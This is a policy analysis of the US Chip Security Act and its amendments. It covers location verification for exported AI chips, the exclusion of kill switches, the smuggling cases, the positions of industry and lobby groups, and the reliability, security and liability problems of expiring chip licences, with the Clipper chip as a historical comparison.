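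Six weeks later, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft for that year's defence bill, also dropped the studies of workload verification and of modifying illicit chips. It doubled the first deadline to one year and listed ways to comply, including on-site audits, certifications from an American company that kept control of the chips, and signals exchanged with a trusted server. A chip might therefore never have to report anything itself if its owner allowed on-site audits.

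The draft was clearly unfinished. It contains a bracketed question about what record Commerce is supposed to keep, and it would have required Commerce to report the results of an assessment a year before the assessment was due. The draft did not become law with that year's defence bill.

The exclusion was in a draft by mid-July 2025, so neither China's summoning of Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July nor Nvidia's August statement against backdoors and kill switches can have prompted it. Chipmakers may well have lobbied earlier, as other changes in the same draft seem to address their concerns. The draft ruled out compulsory hardware for location checks, exempted contract manufacturers that don't design the chips, and let Commerce waive the rules if foreign competitors' chips undermined them. Rehman, who thinks the deadlines are far too long, assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry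 Association lengthened them, but offers no direct evidence.

### The committee's version and its vote

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill. The original May 2025 bill would have required a mechanism that showed where a chip was. In the passage of the amended text that Rehman quotes, the mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which an audit can do without any location technology. Commerce would have a year to choose which methods to require.

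Accounts of the vote differ. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon, while *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gives a count of 42 to 0. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026) confirms that the committee approved the bill with amendments but gives no count. A copy of the committee's record in Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) lists the vote as 42 to 0 "by the Yeas and Nays", meaning members voted by name. The recorded count is the most reliable, but Bloomberg Law's report may have been correct when it was published, because committees often take a voice vote first and hold a roll call later if a member asks for one.

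The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the committee's version to cost the government very little. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), CBO assumed that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expected Commerce to refuse more export licences because of the bill.

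CBO estimated that the bill's mandates would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats such costs as significant. The estimate leaves out what tracking would cost chipmakers. Under the budget rules, a condition for getting an export licence does not count as a mandate, because nobody has a right to export these chips. The only mandate CBO counted would require companies that don't need a licence to give Commerce information when it asks. Unlike with the car and phone laws, Congress can reach foreign data centres through the licences that exporters already need, without regulating domestic sales.

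### The June 2026 amendment

Huizenga tried the defence bill again the next summer. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a fuller timetable:

1. Commerce starts assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law takes effect, and reports to Congress within 210 days on which ones it plans to propose.
2. It publishes proposed regulations within 270 days.
3. It issues a final rule within one year. From then on, exported chips must have some mechanism that can show whether they have been illegally diverted.
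4. Within two years, and then annually for three more, it assesses whether the mechanisms need improving.
5. It may make improvements compulsory, within two years of the assessment that recommended them.

The mechanisms could vary by region and by company. Commerce might accept a signed statement from an American cloud company running its own data centre in Germany, but require a signal from chips that a little-known reseller had shipped to Southeast Asia. A company making such a statement would have to control the chips continuously, including their repair and disposal. The final rule could also require a report if a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce could keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user.

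The table compares the original bill with Huizenga's two amendments.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Draft amendment, August 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it |
| Accepted methods | Not listed | Audits, certifications, signals or others | Audits, attestations, signals or others |
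| Study of modifying illicit chips | Yes | No | No |
| Kill-switch exclusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |

The last row shows a second way the requirements were weakened. Under the 2025 text, a finding by Commerce would have automatically led to a new requirement, but under the June 2026 text, Commerce could study and recommend an improvement without requiring it.

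### What the exclusion leaves open

The exclusion is a rule of construction, a clause that governs how officials and courts read the rest of a law. In the Huizenga amendment of June 2026, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality. Commerce therefore has no duty to require a kill switch, though the clause does not prohibit it from doing so.

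The difference could matter because Commerce can already attach conditions to export licences, and another part of the same clause is evidently meant to preserve its existing enforcement authority. A future Secretary might argue that a licence for an especially risky customer could require chips that stop working if they leave the approved site. Under the amendment, the later assessments also still cover "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

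A chipmaker could make a decent case against such a condition. Congress named kill switches and geofencing specifically, and a court might find it odd if Commerce used the same law's assessments to introduce them. The company could also point out that the sponsors had removed a study of exactly this subject. It is hard to predict how a court would rule, and the case may never arise. But telling a foreign buyer that American law forbids kill switches in exported chips would overstate this clause.

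Two smaller changes loosened one limit in the clause and tightened another. The 2025 drafts did not oblige Commerce to require anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 text changes this to "meaningfully undermine", which allows some added risk. The 2025 drafts also ruled out compulsory "hardware-based" location verification, while the later text rules out requiring any version that needs physical changes to hardware, which leaves firmware and software. The bill would therefore not require the separate checks that researchers want to build into a chip's circuits, even if those checks only reported a location.

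The amendment exempts chips in the United States. It also does little about chips that smugglers have already moved, because the duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip.

### The smuggling cases

The bill went without a vote for most of its first year, and criminal cases helped change that. In the week before the committee met, prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, which charges three people, including a co-founder of the company. Bloomberg Law reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

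The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes how the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to remove and attach labels as part of the dummy-server scheme. On 25 March, the day before the committee voted, the Justice Department announced another case, accusing two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China. The editorial values the chips at $170 million, or about $283,000 each. That is closer to the price of an eight-processor server than of a single chip, so the shipment may have included several times as many chips.

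Prosecutors still had to prove these accusations, which involved far fewer chips than the estimated total of more than 450,000 smuggled chips. A lawmaker could conclude that existing law works or that it falls short, since it can evidently catch smugglers but seems to catch only a small share of the trade.

If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the dummies fooled people who came to look at the servers. That favours signals from the chips over audits alone, which the committee's version of the bill would have allowed Commerce to accept. The case also shows why Commerce should be careful about which companies it allows to vouch for their chips. The accused men were affiliated with an American company, and an American headquarters is one of the things that can qualify a company to do so under the June 2026 amendment. However, Super Micro probably would not have qualified for servers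 it had sold, because it would no longer have controlled them.

### Who supports the bill, and why

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States was going to export advanced chips, it needed confidence that the Chinese military would not get them. This argument can appeal to people who want more exports, because tracking could make a sale to the Gulf acceptable, and to people who want fewer, because tracking could help catch violations.

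Outside Congress, the bill has an unusual mix of supporters. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish foreign-policy institute, endorsed it the day before the committee vote. Its *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that smuggled American chips power Chinese AI models and that the bill would make export controls more effective. CAIS Action Fund, which is linked to the Center for AI Safety and worries about catastrophic risks from AI, defends the bill partly by pointing to the kill-switch exclusion.

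Conservative groups that often favour less regulation also asked for stronger chip export controls in the final defence bill. American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action (the campaigning arm of the Heritage Foundation think tank) made the request in a letter to House leaders. Their letter covered export controls as a whole, including those on chipmaking equipment, so it is weaker evidence of support for tracking in particular.

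These groups wanted to catch smugglers, and none based its case on switching chips off. Some would probably have been uncomfortable defending a federal power to disable private property abroad. The narrower bill let them work together without settling whether the government should have that power.

### Nvidia and the industry association

Nvidia's August 2025 statement raised serious objections to a remote-disable function, but the July draft had already stated that it did not call for one. The objections are much weaker against an audit, or against a signal that only helps establish a chip's location, although any new firmware can introduce flaws.

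The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed tracking. In March 2026 it called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The association fairly described the checks as "new" and "untested". No government had required them on AI chips, and a system that works for willing customers may fail against people trying to deceive it. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of the version the committee approved. That version lets Commerce accept an inspection, which needs no new technology, and limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The association could still worry that officials would misjudge what was feasible, or choose signals when audits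 would have been enough. Those concerns justify careful rules and an appeal process, but they fall well short of showing that nobody could comply.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the original co-sponsors, described the industry's views differently in November 2026. He said that Nvidia's representatives had told him during technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards, and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

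Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation needs support from elsewhere. Some comes from Nvidia, which had confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence tool could indicate which country a customer's chips were in, though it would not discuss whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

The two positions may not contradict each other. An engineer who says "we can do this" may mean that a chip can answer a timed challenge. A trade association that says "infeasible" may be thinking of smaller members without Nvidia's resources, or of a system that has to work in every country and withstand determined cheating. Still, legislators had good reason to discount what the association publicly told Congress was technically possible, because its best-known member was apparently telling a sponsor something much more encouraging in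 private.

### Into the defence bill

Few stand-alone bills about export controls become law, so supporters looked to the annual defence authorisation bill (NDAA), which Congress feels it has to pass. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story reposted by Sen. Banks's office, reported on 15 July 2026 that a package of agreed changes to the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

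The defence bill was in more trouble than usual. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version that week in protest at the war in Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, and that House leaders had arranged to attach a contentious voting bill to it. The chip measure had passed its committee with no votes against it, but its fate now depended on disputes over Iran and voter identification.

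The chip bills also needed the support of Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina. He chairs the Banking Committee, which received Cotton's bill in May 2025, and congressional leaders usually consult the responsible committee before adding an outside measure to the defence bill. He first signalled his support on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes a Politico report calling the endorsement significant.

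The text of the combined bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. It also contains a water-projects act and a forestry act, so many members would have reasons unrelated to chips to vote for it. Shepardson and Freifeld's account of the bill's tracking requirements includes no duty to disable anything, but it omits the kill-switch exclusion and the deadlines.

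Huizenga's June amendment is a reasonable but uncertain guide to both. The exclusion was also in his 2025 drafts, and supporters had been advertising it, so negotiators had little reason to remove it. But they changed other things late in the negotiations. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the MATCH Act had been softened.

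If the bill became law at the end of 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, Commerce would report to Congress in late July 2027 and propose regulations in late September. Tracking would become mandatory by the end of 2027. The first assessment of improvements would be due at the end of 2028, and any improvements Commerce then required could come as late as the end of 2030. The original Senate bill would have required location verification for exported chips by about the end of June 2027.

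None of this was law on 8 December. The House had not yet voted on the combined bill, the Senate would have to pass it too, and the president would have to sign it.

According to McGuire, the bill would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This would cover uses that tracking can't detect. For example, a Chinese company could rent computing time on chips in Malaysia, and a location check would correctly place the chips there. The licence would apply to the people providing or using the access, and the chips would need no new function.

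### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

The final negotiations took place during a scandal. In autumn 2026 it emerged that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang appeared before Congress in early December and denied sharing sensitive information. He was due to testify again on 10 December at a closed hearing of the House Intelligence Committee.

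Shepardson and Freifeld write that the three chip measures gained momentum as lawmakers looked into China's access to American chips after the revelations. Scott endorsed the measures in the same week that Huang appeared, which fits that account. But the scandal can't explain how the bill got that far, because the committee had approved it in March and by July senators were already planning to put it in the defence bill. More likely, the affair weakened Nvidia when private lobbying might have had the most effect, and made it awkward for a senator to be seen helping the company.

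The allegations have almost no bearing on whether tracking would work, because the time a chip's reply takes to reach a server doesn't depend on who runs the company that made the chip. They are somewhat relevant to how far Commerce should rely on chipmakers to choose their own customers and vouch for them, though that would have been a fair question without any scandal.

### Whether giving up disabling helped tracking

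The history only partly supports the idea that tracking advanced because its sponsors disclaimed disabling. Huizenga's August 2025 draft already excluded disabling, set a longer deadline and included the option of audits, but it did not become law that year, so these concessions were not enough by themselves. By the time the committee voted in March 2026, prosecutors had supplied a vivid example of smuggling, and by December Nvidia was in a much weaker position.

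The exclusion may still have been necessary. A bill that let a Secretary of Commerce order shut-offs in exported chips for any foreign-policy reason seems unlikely to have passed 42 to 0, especially with Nvidia publicly opposed to kill switches. Nobody can be sure, because no committee ever voted on the May 2025 version. Minnesota's phone bill similarly passed after legislators dropped a compulsory "kill switch" and settled for any free anti-theft tool. They gave up much of what would have made stolen phones worthless. Congress would be giving up less, since finding smuggled chips is useful even if nobody can stop them from working.

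Tracking would be less useful once the chips were in China, where American investigators can't seize them. If tracking takes effect and smuggling continues, Commerce's register will gradually list more chips that have stopped responding to location checks. The assessment due around the end of 2028 would then give members of Congress an obvious occasion to ask why those chips still work.

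## Reliability and liability objections applied to AI chips

The US rule on impaired-driving detectors is late mainly because no sensor on sale is accurate enough for billions of trips. Errors would add up for AI chips too. A car that wrongly refuses to start strands one driver, but a chip that wrongly shuts down would usually stop a whole training run, which may use tens of thousands of chips.

### How often a licence error would stop a training run

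Suppose that a system of operating licences is nearly perfect and wrongly stops a chip only once in 100,000 chip-days. (A chip-day is one chip running for one day.) The owner of a single chip could expect an error every 274 years. A developer using 100,000 chips at once could expect one every day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one stoppage in a day is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

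Here q is each chip's daily chance of a wrongful stop, and N is the number of chips. In this example, the daily chance of a stoppage is 63%. If q falls to one in a million, that chance drops to about 10%, and the developer could expect a stoppage every ten days.

Large clusters already fail much more often than that. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a paper from the South Korean software company Lablup, repeats those figures and also reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer chips that Lablup helped run.

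Meta's engineers have since published figures for larger jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 chips. For 100,000 chips, it reports one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, which implies nearly three times the failure rate per chip of the smaller job. The paper describes the 100,000-chip figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another.

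The last column of the table shows how much one wrongful licence stop per 100,000 chip-days would add to each cluster's existing failures, assuming eight chips in each of Meta's servers.

| Cluster | Reported failures | Chip-days per failure | Increase from licence errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3, up to 16,384 chips | 419 in 54 days | About 2,100 | 2% |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 17 in 55 days | About 1,600 | 2% |
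| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | About 3,500 | 3% |
| Meta, 100,000 chips | One every 18 minutes | 1,250 | 1% |

Large clusters of AI chips have so many parts that failures are frequent even when each part is very reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets chips exchange data, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose its first network link in under half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

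Developers handle failures by regularly saving the state of the model and restarting from the last save. With 100,000 chips, a restart takes up to ten minutes, so Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a job with a failure every 18 minutes does useful work only 44% of the time. One more failure a day would take up another 0.7% of the day and erase any work the chips had done since the last save.

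Meta's newer method reduces that loss. It divides the chips into groups, each of which trains a copy of the model on different data. If a chip fails, only its group stops, and that group copies the current state from the other groups before rejoining. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. An extra daily failure would then waste about 0.2% of the day.

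A licensing system would still have to be much more reliable than any drunk-driving detector. If it wrongly stopped one chip in 1,000 each day, a job running on 100,000 chips would be interrupted 100 times a day by the licensing system and 80 times by ordinary failures, or once every eight minutes on average. If each restart took ten minutes, the job would hardly progress at all.

Putting many separate checks in each chip makes it harder to meet a reliability target. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 security blocks per chip, each needing two licences a day. If one lapsed block is enough to spoil the chip's work, then keeping stoppages to no more than one in 100,000 days means that no more than one licence in 200 million can fail. Software can recover from some failures by resending a lost message, but it can't repair a worn-out block.

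### What grace periods and spare chips can do

A chip can be set to stop only after several renewal attempts in a row fail. Suppose each of 100,000 chips tries to renew once a day, and one attempt in 1,000 fails at random. If a single failure stopped a chip, 100 chips would stop each day. Requiring two failures in a row would cut that to about one chip every ten days, and requiring three would cut it to about one every 27 years.

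Real failures are often systematic, though. If the authority has recorded the wrong serial number, every attempt will fail until someone corrects it. A chip that renews daily and always holds a week's allowance could keep running for about six days after the first failed renewal, but a smuggled chip would also keep running until its week's allowance ran out.

Restarts are a weak point in Petrie's design, because powering up a chip wipes its allowance. Eight of the 17 failures Lablup recorded were types that call for resetting the chip or rebooting its server. If those steps also wiped the allowance, a large cluster might need new licences dozens of times a day, each within minutes. If the authority issuing them took a day to respond, a ten-minute repair could take a day.

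Operators could avoid most of this by keeping spare chips switched on and licensed. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers out of 63, and Meta keeps standby chips because finding a replacement through its ordinary scheduling system can take up to five minutes. Spares would cover isolated errors well, but they would be useless if the authority went down for longer than the licences lasted, because their licences would expire too.

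Ten-minute restarts also take a lot of engineering. On Lablup's cluster, only four of 12 series of automatic restarts got the job running again. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. But a smaller operator would see fewer licence errors. At one error per 100,000 chip-days, a 504-chip cluster would have one about every 200 days.

Slowing an unlicensed chip could be worse for a large training run than stopping it. The chips wait for one another at every step, so one chip running at a fifth of its normal speed could slow all the others. Lablup notes that slow machines are harder to find than ones that have failed, because they may not report an error.

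### Where chips are easier than cars and guns

A chip can check with certainty whether its licence has lapsed, whereas a car has to infer something about its driver. The people running the chips are also professionals with monitoring tools. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test its diagnostic software, the software identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A chip that reports "licence expired" should be even easier to diagnose.

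Delays are also usually tolerable with AI chips. An interrupted training run can resume from a saved state ten minutes later, but someone who needs a gun during a break-in can't wait that long.

Only the lapse of the licence is certain. The authority may have to use judgement in deciding whether to renew it, for example if a chip answers location checks slowly or its owner has a suspicious customer. NHTSA's concern about false positives then applies, because most chips are where they should be. If 1% of chips were smuggled and a test were right 99% of the time for both smuggled and legitimate chips, half of the chips it flagged would belong to honest owners. Bad records could do similar damage, as they did at the car-loan company USASF.

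The reliability objection is much weaker if licences renew automatically for every registered chip than if renewal depends on someone's suspicions.

### Hospitals, banks and other services that cannot wait

Saving work and resuming it later does little for a service that people need immediately. A hospital may use AI chips to read scans, and a bank may use them to block fraudulent payments. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that criticised the 2025 chip bills, warned that disabling chips in health care or critical infrastructure could endanger lives if the systems around them lacked proper backup. Verizon had a similar worry about disabling the Galaxy Note 7.

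One lapsed licence would rarely cause this kind of harm. A service that answers many separate requests can spread them over small groups of chips, so losing one chip removes only a little capacity. The danger is an error that affects every chip at once, such as a faulty update at the licensing authority.

This danger doesn't show up in average error rates. A rate of one wrongful stop per 100,000 chip-days could mean that one chip in a 100,000-chip data centre stops each day, or that all of them stop together once in 274 years. An operator can prepare for the daily failures with a few spare chips. To prepare for a simultaneous stop, a hospital that relied on the data centre would need a second system that didn't depend on the same authority, and it might be reluctant to pay for something it would probably never use.

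An authority could exempt chips that serve hospitals, but it would have trouble identifying them because a cloud company may move a customer's work between machines many times a day. A more practical safeguard is to let every unlicensed chip keep running small workloads, which some proposed designs already allow. Slowing the chip, as Ma and Forzani propose, would also keep a hospital's system running. But a fallback that suits a hospital is a poor one for a training run, so a designer may need to offer a different one for each.

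### The shut-off as a target

An attacker might want to use the shut-off. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches "create single points of failure". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that companies would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw could let an enemy locate or disable sensitive government systems. Fixing the flaw in new chips would not remove it from old ones.

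CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act requires no such function. That answers the objection to the bill well, but it doesn't address operating licences. The bill's exemption for chips in the United States may also help less than it seems to, because chipmakers might not want to make a separate American model, just as phone makers did not want to make a separate Californian one.

A system of expiring licences is vulnerable to two kinds of attack. A smuggler who stole the authority's signing key could forge licences, which would defeat the control without stopping anyone's chips. A hostile government would gain more by destroying the key or cutting the authority off, since lawful chips would then stop as their licences ran out. Petrie acknowledges that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again.

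He proposes encrypted backups in several places, secure hardware to hold the keys, and emergency delivery of licences by satellite or on physical storage devices. Backups protect against destruction but give a thief more places to look. Requiring several regulators to sign guards against theft, but any one of them could then halt renewals by going offline.

Requiring signatures from any two of three regulators would protect fairly well against both failed renewals and stolen keys. If each regulator were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of renewal attempts would fail if all three had to sign, but only about 0.03% would fail if any two could. A thief would still need to steal two keys.

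Replacing a stolen key could be difficult. Petrie would build the matching public keys permanently into the chip's circuits so that nobody could alter them, but a chip would then keep accepting licences signed with a stolen key for as long as it worked. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. Nvidia's complaint that a hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), is partly justified here. Keys stored in firmware would be easier to replace, but whoever controlled the firmware updates could replace them too.

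AI is making this objection stronger. Ma and Forzani (2026) point out that AI agents can already run commands and change files on the computers that host them, and they treat a frontier model itself as a possible attacker. If attackers can use such agents for more of the work of an intrusion, they can try many more targets. A licensing authority would be an unusually attractive target because a single break-in could affect chips in many countries.

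The authority's servers and the operators' computers that pass on licences would probably be easier to attack than the circuits that check signatures, because they have the same kinds of flaws as other computers. The authority could protect its signing key by keeping it on a computer with no network connection, but it would then struggle to issue new licences within minutes of a restart. It would have to choose between the security of an isolated key and the reliability of quick renewals.

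Chips without a shut-off also face this danger, because an attacker who could sign a malicious firmware update might be able to disable them. That attack works only if operators install the update, though, whereas an expired licence stops a chip without anyone doing anything. A shut-off would therefore add to an existing risk, by an amount that would depend on the design. A system in which one authority issued licences that last a day would be dangerous. Using three independent signers and licences that last for weeks would be far less dangerous, but it would also take longer to stop a smuggler.

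Nvidia, which had favoured optional software, has shifted its position a little. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool. Monitoring a chip is much less dangerous than being able to disable it remotely, but the data could still interest a spy, and Nvidia evidently thinks it can manage that risk.

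### Who would pay for a wrongful shut-off

Suppose a licensing authority confuses two sets of serial numbers and wrongly disables 1,000 chips in Singapore that a cloud company rents to a group of hospitals. Courts appear never to have decided such a case, but under general legal rules, the hospitals and the cloud company would probably bear much of the loss.

The hospitals would probably seek compensation from the cloud company first. Cloud contracts typically offer credits against future bills when a service fails, and exclude liability for lost profits. Many also excuse failures that the company could not control, which might include a government's refusal to renew a licence. A very large customer could negotiate better terms.

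The cloud company could seek compensation from the chipmaker, which would answer that the chips worked as designed when they had no licence. American commercial law generally lets businesses limit by contract their liability to each other for financial losses. Suing outside the contract would be difficult too. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer can't bring a product-liability claim when a defective product damages only itself. Most states have a similar rule for purely financial losses.

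An injured patient would have a stronger claim, because those limits mainly concern financial losses. The patient would still have to show that a defect in the chip or the licensing system caused the injury, and the chipmaker would ask why the hospital had no backup. The European Union's new product-liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, covers software and lets individuals claim for death or injury, but it does not let a data centre claim for lost business. It gives manufacturers a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, though it is unclear whether an American export rule would count.

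The authority that made the mistake may be the hardest party to sue. If it were a US agency, a claimant would need the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits over negligence by federal employees. The act excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and withholding a licence on suspicion could be one. A clerical error would be easier to challenge, but the act also excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to any injury suffered abroad, even if officials' actions in the United States caused it. Since an export rule would apply to chips abroad, this exclusion could defeat most claims.

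An owner might instead argue that the government had taken its property and owed compensation under the US Constitution. That claim would be hard to win over a temporary stoppage, particularly for a foreign company with chips outside the United States. An international licensing body might be no easier to sue, because treaties often give such organisations immunity from national courts. A private company running the system under contract would have less protection, but it would presumably demand a cap on its liability before taking the job.

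### What the chip bills provide

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment has no clause on who pays for a wrongful shut-off, and had little need for one because it doesn't call for shut-offs. A false alarm would lead to a report and perhaps an investigation, while the chips kept running. Companies that break the rules would face penalties under the Export Control Reform Act, but the amendment doesn't compensate an honest buyer who loses business because Commerce wrongly suspects smuggling.

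The amendment would also make Commerce's mistakes harder to challenge. It applies Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision in court. A company could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but those arguments would do little to help it contest an ordinary error.

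This gap would matter much more if Commerce later used its existing powers to require expiring licences in chips for risky customers. An exporter that had accepted this condition would be in a weak position to object to it, and the foreign buyer might have no direct dealings with Commerce. California's phone law at least protected shops when a lock failed.

Congress could set a fixed payment for wrongful stops, much as a court accepted $500 for each car that USASF wrongly disabled. The right amount would depend on what the chip was doing. An eight-chip server costs roughly $283,000, judging by one of the 2026 smuggling cases, so a chip that lasts five years costs about $19 a day. That would be reasonable compensation for the hardware if the chip worked alone. But if stopping it left 100,000 chips idle for ten minutes, the idle hardware would cost about $13,000, and a day-long stoppage would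 cost nearly $2 million, before counting electricity, staff or lost customers.

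## Political and civil-liberties objections inside the United States

A fixed payment might satisfy a company whose chips were shut off by mistake, but not someone who thinks the government should have no power to shut them off. Gun owners and drivers have made that argument about their own guns and cars. Few Americans own a data-centre chip, so a shut-off in AI chips would have different opponents.

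### Who would organise against a shut-off

Opponents of smart guns could draw on millions of gun owners, whose boycott of Smith & Wesson showed how badly they could hurt a company. Drivers in 1974 had no comparable movement, but the seat-belt interlock annoyed so many of them that Congress ended the requirement. A shut-off in AI chips would mainly burden a few chipmakers, led by Nvidia, and the cloud companies that buy their chips in bulk. These companies can pay for lobbyists, lawyers and technical studies, but hardly any voters would notice a licence check inside a server.

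Voters have also turned against data centres. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven bills meant to make the industry cover its own costs, a change from his earlier vetoes (LAist, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, 2026). Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new data-centre bills in Congress and the state legislatures over 12 months. About 11% of the bills in the 2026 sessions dealt with creating or increasing incentives for data centres, down from 32% in his count a year earlier.

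Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, but Newsom's change of mind supports the same conclusion. The anger is mostly about local costs and AI in general, so it may never become support for shut-offs. Still, a member of Congress who voted to require them would probably get few complaints from constituents.

If a mandate covered the graphics cards in home computers, millions of gamers would own the affected product. Nvidia would then have allies among its customers, as gunmakers do among gun owners.

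### Whether a few large companies are easier to regulate

A rule is easier to enforce on a few companies than on thousands. New Jersey has to supervise more than 300 gun shops, while a chip rule could cover most of the market by applying to Nvidia alone.

In 1994 Congress required telephone carriers to make sure that police could still carry out lawful wiretaps as networks became digital. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes a compromise in which carriers did not have to decrypt calls that customers had encrypted themselves. Congress also authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt their equipment. A chip mandate could include similar concessions.

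But the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake usually out-organise large ones whose members each have little to lose. Nvidia would bear so much of the cost of a chip mandate that fighting one would be worthwhile even if it had to do so alone. It also knows more about its chips than any regulator does, so legislators would depend on it to tell them what is possible.

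The companies may not stay united, however. California's phone-lock bill passed after Apple and Microsoft dropped their opposition, though the wireless trade group still opposed it. A chipmaker might similarly accept a remote shut-off in return for permission to export more chips. A cloud company would have less reason to agree, since someone else could shut off chips it owns.

Concentration therefore probably makes a mandate harder to pass but easier to carry out. It also means that one company could settle the matter quickly by changing its mind.

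### The Clipper chip

The closest precedent in the chip industry began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls made on an ordinary phone. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government persuaded AT&T to replace the encryption with a new system from the National Security Agency (NSA), and in return agreed to buy a significant quantity of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

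The White House announced the system, called the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had its own secret key. The government kept a copy, with one half at the Treasury and the other at a Commerce Department agency.
2. At the start of a call, the chip created a temporary key to scramble the conversation. It also sent a short block of data containing a copy of that temporary key, which only someone with the chip's own key could read.
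3. Investigators with legal authority could record the call, get both halves of the chip's key from the two agencies, and use them to recover the temporary key.

Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone. The government relied on its own purchases to create a market, and on export rules that treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could export Clipper products freely but would struggle to get a licence for other equally secure products.

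The Clipper plan had very little support outside the government. Only two of the 320 comments the Commerce agency received were favourable. Civil-liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys to private conversations, and a petition against the plan gathered more than 50,000 signatures, a very large number for the early internet. A trade association of 26 large computer companies questioned whether the plan made economic sense, since the chips were expensive and came from a single supplier. AT&T was a member despite selling a Clipper phone. Many critics also expected the government to ban other kinds of encryption eventually. Foreign customers had even less reason to trust the system, because the agencies holding the keys didn't answer to them.

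In February 1994 the government adopted Clipper as a federal standard anyway. A poll the next month found that 80% of Americans opposed it.

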